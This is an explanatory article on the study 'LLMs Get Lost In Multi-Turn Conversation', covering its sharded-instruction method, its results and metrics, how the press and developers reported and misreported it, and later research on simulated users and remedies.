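# How the press and researchers received the study "LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation"

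## What did the study test, and what did it find?

"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" tested how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, perform when a user explains a task bit by bit. Its main finding was that 15 models scored 39% lower on average when a task arrived over several messages instead of one. The study, by Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research and Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research, appeared in May 2025. The machine-learning conference ICLR gave it an Outstanding Paper award in April 2026.

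Most tests of language models present a complete instruction and grade a single reply. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that people often begin with an underspecified request, one that leaves out details needed to complete the task, and supply those details over later turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). In most multi-turn tests before 2025, each turn posed a subtask that a grader could mark separately, so a model seldom had to combine details from different turns into one answer.

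### One problem in five pieces

Laban and colleagues split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One math problem concerns Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs 5 hours. The first of the problem's five shards asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If a model answers after the user gives the rate and the target but before the user mentions melting, its answer will be 3 hours. That is reasonable given what the user has written so far, but the model has to abandon it when the last shard arrives.

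The researchers then gave each instruction to the models in three settings. In the full setting, the model received the original text in one message. In the concatenated setting, it received all the shards as bullet points in one message. In the sharded setting, it received the shards over several turns, at most one per message. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed the cuts, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also discarded any instruction whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the original's score in trial runs, since a drop that large suggested that the cutting had lost information.

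A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user in the sharded setting. This simulated user has all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best as the next message, and rewords it casually. If the tested model asks about a missing detail, the simulated user can reply with the relevant shard. If no shard covers the question, it replies with something like "I don't know". The tested model is not told that details are missing.

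Every complete answer gets a score, and the best one counts. The conversation stops at the first correct answer or when the shards run out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in the revised conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that this rule favours the sharded setting, where a model may have several tries. A model that says 3 hours and later 5 hours gets full marks for the snowball problem. An early wrong guess therefore doesn't itself lower the score, and the model loses marks only if it never gets to 5.

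### Tasks, models and measures

The six tasks have 90 to 120 instructions each, about 600 in all. In Code, the model writes a Python function. In Database, it turns a plain English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. In Actions, it writes the commands that make software carry out a request, such as playing 20 minutes of Taylor Swift on Spotify. In Math, it solves elementary word problems like Jay's. Answers to these four tasks are right or wrong and score 100 or 0. In Data-to-text, the model writes a caption for a table, and in Summary, it writes a summary with citations of about twenty documents. Answers to these two can score anywhere from 0 to 100. Neither task uses the simulated user, because the model has to produce an updated answer at every turn anyway.

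The 15 models ranged from small, self-hosted ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest date from April 2025. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each setting, except that two of the smaller models skipped Summary because its documents were too long for them. The experiment included more than 200,000 conversations and cost roughly $5,000. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* contains the code needed to repeat the procedure.

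Ten runs per instruction allow more than an average. Writing S for the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction, the authors define two further measures:

- aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S
- unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude measures how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability measures the gap between a good run and a bad one. Laban and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model whose average falls from 90 to 60 on ten instructions. In the full setting, the model always solves nine of the ten and never solves the last. If it has lost abilities, it might now always solve six and never solve four, so aptitude drops to 60 and unreliability stays at 0. If it has become less reliable instead, it might solve each of the same nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, so aptitude stays at 90 and unreliability rises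 from 0 to 90.

On right-or-wrong tasks, high aptitude means that a model can find the answer, even if it usually doesn't. A model that solves an instruction in three runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on that instruction.

### Results

Every model scored lower in the sharded setting than in the full one on every task, except that Cohere's Command-A went from 27.7 to 27.9 on Data-to-text. Averaged over the tasks, the models kept between 50.5% (OLMo-2 13B) and 66.1% (Llama 4 Scout) of their scores in the full setting. Stronger models lost about as large a share as weaker ones. Reasoning at length before replying, as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 do, did not help either; they kept 64.1% and 60.8%, respectively.

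Aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. With the same model and instruction, a good sharded run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one on average. The authors use the phrase "lost in conversation" for this combination of a modest loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability.

Rewording cannot be the cause of the drop, because concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full ones. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the 80% filter removed the instructions whose scores fell most when they were cut into pieces. But the sharded runs used the same remaining instructions, in the same pieces, and averaged about 61% of full scores. Spreading a task over several turns is not enough to cause the drop either. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than with the whole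 document at once. New sentences in that task added work without changing what the model had already done, whereas a late shard about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Why 39% and "90% to 65%" are different figures

The abstract gives a drop of 39%. The introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% in relative terms. The 39% comes from taking each task's sharded score as a share of its full score, averaging those shares over the tasks for each model, and then averaging over the models. GPT-4.1's results show how it works:

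| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Sharded as share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75.2% |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49.5% |
| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66.4% |
| Data-to-text | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52.4% |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77.1% |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50.2% |

The last column averages 61.8%, a relative drop of 38.2%. This calculation gives every task equal weight, however low its scores, so a 13-point loss on Summary counts twice as much as a 24-point loss on Code. Averaged directly, GPT-4.1's raw scores fall 27 points, from 76.2 to 49.0.

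Laban and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 90 and 65. The 90 cannot be an average over all six tasks, since the best model by that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages only 78. Nor is it the average for the four right-or-wrong tasks, which is 84 across the 15 models. A figure caption in the 2025 text gave another number, 35%, which the authors changed to 39% for the conference. Readers can recompute only the 39% from the published scores, and only as a relative drop. It does not mean that models lost 39 points or that 39% of conversations failed.

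### Four proposed causes

The authors searched the conversation logs for what goes wrong, and they name four habits.

Models answer too early. In Code and Math, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This comparison does not control for the instruction, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of problems that models tend to answer early.

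Once models have given an answer, they rely on it in later attempts. Those attempts grow over the conversation, ending up 20 to 300% longer than answers in the single-message settings. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 in full ones. In one example from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B is asked to count the calories in a batch of pastries. It makes up four kinds before the user has named any, and is still adjusting their calories three turns later. Its final answer is 45,000, which covers only the muffins; the correct total for the muffins and cinnamon rolls is 85,000.

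Models also neglect the middle of a conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, while 8% went to documents from turn two and 8% to documents from turn three. Models also write too much. On five of the six tasks, all except Actions, the shortest replies went with scores 10 to 50% higher than the longest. This evidence is better controlled than the evidence on early answers because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. It is still a correlation, and a model that is already making errors may well write more.

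### Attempted fixes

Laban and colleagues tried four remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. One was to lower the temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full setting, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at zero temperature, and the researchers suggest that a one-word difference in an early turn can change the rest of a conversation.

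For the conference version, Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask for clarification. This raised the average score over four tasks only slightly, from 59.1 to 60.2. Scores rose by almost 7 points on Code but fell by 6 on Actions.

Repeating the user's information worked better. One variant adds a final message restating all the shards after an ordinary sharded conversation, and the other repeats the earlier shards in every new message. The scores below are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks. The percentages show how much of the multi-turn gap (full score minus sharded score) each variant recovers.

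| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Final recap | Repetition at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 (52%) | 65.3 (18%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 (44%) | 61.8 (31%) |

"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" puts the benefit of repetition at 15 to 20%, which fits GPT-4o but understates the gain for the smaller model. The paper describes the recap as unrealistic, since nobody in a real conversation knows in advance which message will be the last. After the recap, GPT-4o has every detail in a single message, as in the concatenated setting, but it scores 76.6, compared with 90.9 in a fresh conversation. Missing information cannot explain that 14-point gap. The earlier exchange, including its wrong answers, seems to lower the score. Though the recap is unrealistic, this result is still probably the paper's best support for the idea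 that models rely too much on their own previous attempts.

### Two shards or eight

Giving a chatbot one detail per message is extreme, and "LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" calls its design a stress test. To find out how much it mattered that the instructions were split so finely, the researchers took 31 of them and merged the shards of each to make versions of the same problem with one to eight shards.

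Splitting an instruction into just two shards made both tested models less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with everything in one message to 49 with two shards, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45. Laban and colleagues conclude that granularity makes no major difference to reliability and that only giving everything at once helps. The GPT-4o results don't fit the claim about granularity well. Its unreliability kept rising, though unevenly, from 49 with two shards to 71 with eight. Its aptitude stayed around 90 over that range, but its 10th-percentile score fell from 38 to 19. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability peaked at 65 with three shards and ended at 56 with eight. The test covered only 31 instructions and two models, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. These instructions were also more complex than most in the study, which may exaggerate the jump at two shards. Still,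 for GPT-4o at least, a user who needs two messages seems to be noticeably better off than one who needs eight.

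## How was the study reported, and what advice was drawn from it?

Forum users and bloggers were discussing the study within weeks of its release in May 2025. News sites reported it at the end of that month and again in February 2026, ICLR gave it an award in April 2026, and consultants were still drawing lessons from it that autumn. Most accounts got the main finding right, but several got figures wrong. Several also blamed the length of a conversation, although the experiment tested the effect of details that arrive late.

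### First reactions on forums

Programmers discussed the paper on the forum Hacker News in May 2025. Many commenters thought it confirmed their own experience that it is better to start a new chat once a model has gone wrong. Some used the edit button in ChatGPT and Claude to rewrite an earlier message, which removes the bad reply from the history the model reads. Others asked the model for a summary of the conversation, corrected it by hand and pasted it into a new chat.

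These habits are older than the study. Laban and colleagues cite a Reddit thread in which users of Cursor, a coding tool, recommend opening new conversations whenever possible. The agreement on Hacker News is only weak confirmation, because people who abandon a chat when it goes wrong seldom find out whether it would have recovered.

One commenter had a different experience. He spent two weeks debugging a network connection with Gemini, in a conversation of about 350,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and found the fault. The model was only occasionally wrong about his current settings. But he had uploaded the documentation and described his setup at the start, and he told the model whenever he had ruled something out. His conversation was therefore closer to the study's full setting than to its sharded one.

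Other commenters complained that models guess instead of asking questions, but another replied that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 often asked him for details before starting, especially on work that would need several rounds of review. Both models still got lost in the study. A model may well ask questions about a handbook chapter and still guess at a short math problem. Some readers doubted that models know when a question is needed. The authors' later experiment partly supports this doubt, since telling GPT-4o it could ask for clarification barely changed its average score.

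On OpenAI's developer forum, the user who started the thread *Interesting research* found the method "a little artificial" but was surprised that models failed on such simple problems. One user replied that GPT-4o stayed coherent for them until the chat reached its maximum length. Another objected that the experiment left out real users and the summaries and personalisation that products like ChatGPT add to a model. The reply about GPT-4o doesn't contradict the study, because good sharded runs often still succeeded and a user can have many of them.

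Academic readers also noticed the paper early. On 17 May 2025, the UCSF NeuroAI Lab's blog post *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* recommended it and reported a test of a real-time version of GPT-4o. The model answered a riddle about Sally's sisters correctly when the riddle came first, but incorrectly after some small talk. If this was more than chance, it is a different effect from the one in the study, because the model still had all the information it needed.

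### Errors in the news reports

The Decoder published an early news report, *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*, which Library Learning Space (2025) reposted with the date 28 May. The Decoder explained sharding correctly, listed all four habits that the authors blame, and separated the small loss of aptitude from the large rise in unreliability. But it wrote that accuracy had dropped "from about 90 percent to just 51 percent", while the paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 65%. The Decoder seems to have subtracted the 39% relative drop from 90 as if it were 39 percentage points, and the repost repeated the error.

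By coincidence, 51 is closer than the authors' own 65 to the models' average sharded score on the four right-or-wrong tasks, which is 49.

The Decoder also reported that none of the technical fixes "made a meaningful difference", but the final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's multi-turn gap. The authors are partly to blame for the mistake, because they call such remedies "ineffective" in their conclusion but credit them with some success in the body of the paper. The blogger felix-zhenghao described the result more accurately, writing that both forms of repetition helped but fell well short of single-turn performance.

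The press covered the study again nine months later. Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* is undated, but it had appeared by 23 February 2026, when RBC-Ukraine's *AI chatbots get dumber?* credited it. The Windows Central article, which credits a site called NeuroNad, reports the same fall from 90% to 65% as the paper and clearly explains premature answers and replies that grow longer.

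According to its headline, however, reliability "tanks by 112%", when in fact unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues define reliability as 100 minus unreliability, so it cannot fall by more than 100%. If unreliability rose by 112% to about 50 points, it started near 24, so reliability fell by about a third, from roughly 76 to 50.

Windows Central also wrote that the researchers "analyzed 200,000+ AI conversations", without mentioning that the conversations were simulated. Readers could easily take this for a study of real people's chats that showed how often users run into the problem, which the experiment did not measure. RBC-Ukraine repeated the omission. It also attributed a drop of about 15% to overall performance, just after reporting that accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Windows Central had correctly attributed the 15% drop to aptitude.

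### Are longer conversations the problem?

The Decoder and Windows Central both blamed longer conversations in their headlines, and the design studio Big Medium opened its note on the paper the same way. This is the most common misreading, though it is partly right, since GPT-4o did become less reliable as the number of shards rose from two to eight. But most of the extra unreliability was already there at two, and spreading a translation over several turns did no noticeable harm. A long chat in which every request is complete differs from a short one in which the user leaves a necessary detail until last.

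Big Medium's summary of the mechanism, that the models "talk when they should listen", is better than its opening. In its blog post *From Turn 1 to Turn 10*, Maxim AI, which sells tools for testing AI products, also blames missing details.

### The ICLR award

On 23 April 2026, ICLR named the paper one of two Outstanding Papers. Twelve committee members started with 36 papers that area chairs had flagged or reviewers had scored very highly. They consulted specialists on each paper and shortlisted five. The conference's program chairs made the final choice after a vote.

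The committee's main reason was that most training data consists of plain text or single exchanges, while people use the models in conversations. It praised the "exceptional experimental design and methodology" and the method's scalability. Despite concerns about dated models, it considered the conclusions still relevant. Unlike Windows Central, the committee mentioned underspecified instructions, but it also referred to a marked decrease in both aptitude and reliability, whereas the paper found a marked decrease only in reliability.

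Microsoft lists the prize as a "Best Paper Award", and some later posts use that name. In October 2026, Microsoft Research also interviewed Neville for a podcast episode, *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us*, about her career and her work on "surprising failures" of AI.

### Restart and consolidate

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone badly to start a new one with the same information. They recommend first gathering the requirements into a single message, if necessary by asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far". The Decoder passed on both pieces of advice.

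The evidence strongly favors giving a model all the instructions in one message. Models did nearly as well with concatenated instructions as with the originals, and GPT-4o did much better with a single complete message in a new conversation than with a recap at the end of an old one. Repeating the details one at a time in a new conversation is less promising. The result may be better because outcomes vary so much between runs, but the process is just as unreliable.

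The researchers did not test having the model write the summary. Their concatenated instructions came from their own checked shards. A model that has already made up a detail might include it in the list of requirements, and a commenter on Hacker News made a similar point about asking a model to clean up its own history. Another commenter had found that Cursor's automatic summaries left out too much. Users would benefit from reading the summary before pasting it, as some forum readers already did.

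To know when to restart, a user has to notice that the answer is wrong, which is harder with a plausible number than with a program that crashes. A misunderstanding is also not always a reason to give up on a chat. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 real conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. They found some friction in 49.7% of them, and in 78.7% of those the user actively tried to recover. They describe friction as often productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. They did not test the restart advice, since they did not compare these chats with fresh attempts or check whether the final answers were correct. Their findings are still a reason not to read "get lost and do not recover" as a rule about every conversation.

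The advice has also become a recommendation to write a full brief before starting. This fits the results but is difficult for many users. Shao and colleagues found that most people give Claude vague, high-level goals. Some don't yet know what they want, and Laban and colleagues say that working this out is one purpose of having a conversation. They call their two recommendations cumbersome and hope that better models will make them unnecessary.

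Windows Central notes that Microsoft blamed poor prompting for complaints about its Copilot assistant in 2024, and presents the study as building on that premise. But Laban and colleagues' main demand is that the companies that build models work on reliability as well as ability.

### What agent builders took from it

An agent uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, often calling tools. Developers usually build agents with a framework, software that decides what text the model receives at each step. Laban and colleagues consider whether models need any multi-turn ability of their own if a framework such as LangChain can manage the conversation and give them one complete request at a time. They treat the final recap and the repetition at each turn as simple versions of such a framework. Because models did worse with both than in the full and concatenated settings, the researchers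 argue that models should handle multi-turn conversations natively.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that repeating the user's information is not enough when the model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, as they did in both variants. It leaves open whether a framework would do well enough if it deleted those answers and sent only what the user has written so far, in one new message. Once all the details are in, that is the concatenated setting, in which GPT-4o did well. Deleting the answers has a drawback, because users often want the model to revise an earlier draft rather than write a new one. One developer in the OpenAI forum thread described building something similar, a single message that holds the current state of the work and replaces the usual back-and-forth, but gave no measurements.

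Drew Breunig (2025) brought the study to a wider audience among agent builders in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*. He describes four ways in which context, meaning all the text a model receives before it replies, can go wrong. The study is his main example of "context clash", in which new information conflicts with something already in the context. He argues that the model's early wrong answers stay in the context and influence the final one, which matches the study's explanation.

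He also writes that o3's score dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. Those numbers are percentages of its score in the full setting, the first for concatenated instructions and the second for sharded ones. Its actual average score across the six tasks fell from 70 to 43.

Breunig concludes that the finding "does not bode well for agent builders", because agents collect material from documents, tools and other models, and these sources may contradict each other. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the study, in which the model's own guesses conflicted with details that the user supplied later. Breunig's longer version of *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents*, which the technology publisher O'Reilly republished, adds six remedies. Two of them, pruning (removing unneeded material from the context) and summarising (replacing a long history with a short account), address the study's problem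 fairly directly. His evidence for the remedies comes from other work. Anthropic, for example, reported that a lead model with several helpers, each with its own context, did 90.2% better than a single model on its internal test of research tasks.

### Context rot is a different effect

Advice about agents also often mentions "context rot". Willison (2025) credits the term to a Hacker News user, who suggested it in June 2025 for the way output gets worse as a context grows, especially one full of distractions and dead ends. The user saw this begin at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5, even when the material was good. *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, then tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

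Willison's *How to Fix Your Context* lists all four of Breunig's failures as patterns of context rot, so the study's effect came to be counted as context rot too. The two overlap, since a model's wrong guess is a kind of dead end. But a model can get lost in a conversation of two short turns, and only one of the study's six tasks, Summary, involved long inputs. Length may still play a small part. A sharded conversation is longer than a single message because it includes the model's replies, and felix-zhenghao summarises other research in which longer inputs lowered performance even without distracting content. However, length can hardly explain the whole drop in exchanges as short as the one about Jay's snowballs.

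Context rot and an early wrong guess may need different remedies. Some coding agents automatically summarise their history when the context is nearly full. That may help with context rot, but it comes much too late for a model that guessed wrong in its first reply and has relied on that guess ever since.

### Does the study apply to supervising agents?

The adviser Mark Neely (2026) goes furthest in applying the study to agents. In his LinkedIn post of 31 October, *The brief decides the outcome (Microsoft Research)*, he describes the experiment accurately, including its use of simulated conversations. He argues that organisations expect to steer agents as they work, but that such steering "is far weaker than it feels" and the opening instructions decide most of the outcome.

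The study tested no long-running agents, only models that wrote short programs, queries, commands and texts and could not run a program, see an error message and try again, as a coding agent does. It also didn't test steering in the usual sense, because the simulated user supplied missing details but never told the model that an answer was wrong. Neely writes that later corrections did not get the models back on track, but a manager who tells an agent to discard its plan because it rests on a false assumption gives a much clearer correction than anything in those conversations. A clearer correction might still not work better, since the recap result suggests that a model's old attempts can do harm even after it has every detail.

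Neely opens by saying that the quality of a conversation is "largely settled before the second turn begins", which does not fit the results well. All ten sharded runs of an instruction began with the same shard, but good and bad runs still ended about 50 points apart on average. So a great deal depended on what happened after the user's first message, including chance.

He recommends restarting a failed conversation with all the information included instead of patching it. This advice is close to the paper's own and is better supported for chats. Restarting an agent that has worked for hours also discards correct work, a drawback that doesn't arise with a five-message math problem.

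## Are the simulated users realistic, and is the model to blame?

Few people talk to a chatbot the way the simulated user does. It states its overall goal in the first message, then adds at most one detail per message until the model finds the answer or has all the information it needs.

Some of these rules make the test harder than an ordinary chat and others make it easier. Giving one detail at a time makes it harder, since many people would put several requirements in their first message. The test is easier in that the simulated user, unlike some real people, is never unclear about its goal, never forgets a requirement and never gives up. It also rarely objects to a wrong answer, which probably makes the test harder. Laban and colleagues noticed a few objections, such as "No, I want to sort in XYZ way", but nothing in the simulator's instructions encouraged them.

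### What the hand check can show

Laban and colleagues read a sample of simulated conversations from the four right-or-wrong tasks. They report errors in fewer than 5% of cases, and errors that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. The simulated user revealed exactly one shard in 96% of its messages, and 98.4% of its messages suited the conversation, for instance by giving a yes or no when the model had asked for one. Other language models decided whether a reply contained an answer, correctly in 95.2% of cases, and extracted that answer, correctly in 97%. Laban and colleagues judged 97.8% of the conversations valid overall. The sample size is unclear because the main text gives it as "several hundred", the appendix as 200 and a table caption as 100.

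A malfunctioning simulator therefore can't explain a 39% drop. But the authors compared the simulator's messages with the shards, not with anything real users had written, so the check shows only that the simulator followed its rules, not that people behave like this.

Laban and colleagues did not claim that their simulated users behave like real ones. In May 2025 they wrote that their conversations "are not representative of human-AI conversations" and that the simulation was a tool for studying models rather than users. In the conference version they put this more strongly, calling the work a "controlled underspecification stress test" and not a direct measurement of how models behave with real users.

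Laban and colleagues also changed how they describe the shards. In 2025 they wrote that they had reviewed GPT-4o's proposed cuts and edited them when necessary. In 2026 they wrote that they had merged, split, reordered and reworded shards so that each was something a user might reasonably write in one message. This fits poorly with their formal definition of sharding, under which an instruction should yield as many shards as possible, each with a single piece of information. They still concede that such small pieces are "unrealistic and potentially adversarial". Editing can make each message sound natural, but it can't do much to make a conversation of five such messages in a row realistic.

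### Are real conversations worse?

In both versions, the authors argue that the simulated user's lack of realism most likely makes the experiment underestimate how often models get lost with real people. The simulated user is very orderly, whereas real people may misunderstand terms, leave in frustration or want something impossible.

This reply mixes up two reasons a conversation might fail. The model may stick to an early guess, which is what the experiment studied, or the user may never mention a necessary detail, in which case even a perfectly reliable model would fail. Forgetful users will make more conversations fail, but that doesn't mean models will stick to early guesses more often.

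Real users sometimes change their minds, which could make their conversations harder for models than the simulated ones. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, using scripts in which the user adds a detail, revises one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or moves on to a related task. On math problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% with everything in one message, 96% when the user added details at two later points, 97% when the user revised two details, and 87.5% when the user changed task twice. Revisions did not hurt GPT-5.5 more than late details on any of the four benchmarks, so a user who openly changes their mind is not obviously harder to serve than the one in the original experiment. Changing the task did more harm than late details in math and database questions, but not in web search or software engineering.

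Another question is how much people leave out. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues, in which annotators hired to convey a fully specified task in a chat gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time. The annotators had the instruction in front of them, so people who are still working out what they want might well do worse.

Real users could also make conversations easier by answering the model's questions, giving most details at once or correcting mistakes. The simulated user in the original experiment already answers questions, and the version with two to eight shards suggests that GPT-4o does better when it gets the details in larger pieces. Corrections have been tested much less. In the final recap, the user tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, but only after revealing every shard. The researchers did not have the user object right after the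 first wrong guess, which might help more.

### More realistic simulated users

GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in the original study, imitates people poorly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared it with UserLM-8b, a small model they trained on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. A detector of AI-written text rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human on average, UserLM-8b's 80% and GPT-4o-mini's close to zero. UserLM-8b was also much better at recognising when a conversation should end.

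The researchers then had each simulator play the user in 65 math and coding tasks with GPT-4o, using the setup from the original study. GPT-4o scored 73.2 with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 74.6 with another copy of GPT-4o, and 57.4 with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues conclude that models perform worse with more realistic users, which would support the claim that they do worse in real conversations than in simulated ones.

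However, UserLM-8b differed in content as well as style. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with roughly 85 to 87% for the other two. It was also much more likely to add demands of its own (43.8%, against 9.5% for GPT-4o-mini), such as a name for the function or a ban on Python's built-in min and max. A model cannot solve a problem if it never receives the numbers, and a program that follows an added rule may fail the original tests. So part of the 17-point difference probably comes from UserLM-8b's omissions and additions.

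Newer simulators have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real conversations still scored 28.2% higher than the best simulator, UserLM-2.0, on naturalness and 8.0% higher on covering the task. A simulator that leaves out more of the task than real users do makes the tested model look worse than it is.

### Comparisons with people

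Studies comparing simulated users with real ones find errors in both directions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated dialogues with about 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of use. The simulators tended to miss the friction that people bring to a conversation, so results from tests that use them could be too optimistic, which agrees with Laban and colleagues.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The simulators gave more information up front than people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. The original study avoids the first problem, and may even overcorrect for it, by limiting its simulated user to one shard per message. But its simulated user still pushes back less than people do, so the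 models may have had less help than a real user would give them.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated user, so its average success rate with the simulated user was 50% by design. GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants.

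The averages are close, but the results for individual difficulty levels are not. GPT-4o succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated user, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in three runs out of five. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks arises because the researchers selected tasks with a success rate of zero, which could not fall any lower.

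Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent for 24.5%, compared with 40% and 48.9% for simulated users. Real users cause trouble that simulated ones don't, as Laban and colleagues expected, but in this test most of that trouble was not the agent's fault. A high failure rate with real people would therefore not by itself show that models get lost more often.

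GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with real users who spoke Standard American English but 39.4% of the time with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated user also predicted GPT-4o's results less accurately for the second group.

Neither τ-bench study measured the multi-turn gap with people, since neither varied whether users gave their details all at once or bit by bit. Shao and colleagues classified Claude conversations but did not check whether the final answers were correct, so their work doesn't measure the gap either.

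### Liu and colleagues: a mismatch of intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores drop but dispute the cause. Companies train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so when a request is incomplete, it is rational for a model to guess what a typical user would want. The guess fails when this particular user wants something else. Liu and colleagues call the simulated user "lazy" because it moves on to its next detail without objecting to the guess, and the model treats this as approval. On this view, scores drop because the interaction breaks down, not because the model becomes less capable.

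They express the argument as a formula. If C is the conversation so far, I is what the user intends and R is the model's reply, then:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C), summed over all possible intentions I

P(R | I) stands for ability, meaning how the model would reply if it knew the user's intention. P(I | C) stands for how well it infers that intention from the conversation. In the snowball problem, a model can do the arithmetic with or without melting, but at first it can't know that melting matters. Liu and colleagues argue that ability stays roughly constant over a conversation while inference gets worse, because people write in fragments and leave things out. They say a bigger model would not help, because the missing details aren't in the conversation and all models assume much the same "average user".

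The formula assumes that once a model knows the intention, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its reply. The recap result is evidence against this, because GPT-4o had little left to infer after the recap but still did much worse than in a fresh conversation. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.5 on database questions. Restating the full current request at every turn helped, but the model still scored lower than when it got everything in a single message.

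The point about missing details holds early in a conversation, but by the last turn the user has supplied every shard, and models do well when they get the same shards in one message.

Liu and colleagues argue that model size doesn't help, because the relative loss in the original results is about the same for all models. They put this loss at around 60%, but that is the share of their scores that the models kept. The losses are similar across models, but they would also be similar if all the models tended to make the same mistakes.

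### Testing a Mediator

Liu and colleagues propose putting a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. Another model, the Refiner, writes rules for the Mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete versions of the same instructions. The Refiner gets five examples per task, which the researchers removed from the test. One of its rules is to collect all the numbers and relationships the user has given and ignore the assistant's replies.

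They tested this on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with five runs per instruction. They also put the shards in a logical order, mistakenly believing that Laban and colleagues had shuffled them at random. The original simulator chose whichever shard best fitted the conversation. Scores still fell with the shards in logical order, so a confusing order cannot be the main cause of the drop.

| Model | Full | Sharded | With Mediator | Share of gap recovered |
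|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues give GPT-5.2's average in the full setting as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. The Mediator helped most on Actions, where all three models gained at least 40 points. It also made results more consistent, reducing the average gap between the best and worst of five runs by 14 to 17 points. Going by the individual task figures, the gap was still 14 to 27 points wider than in the full setting.

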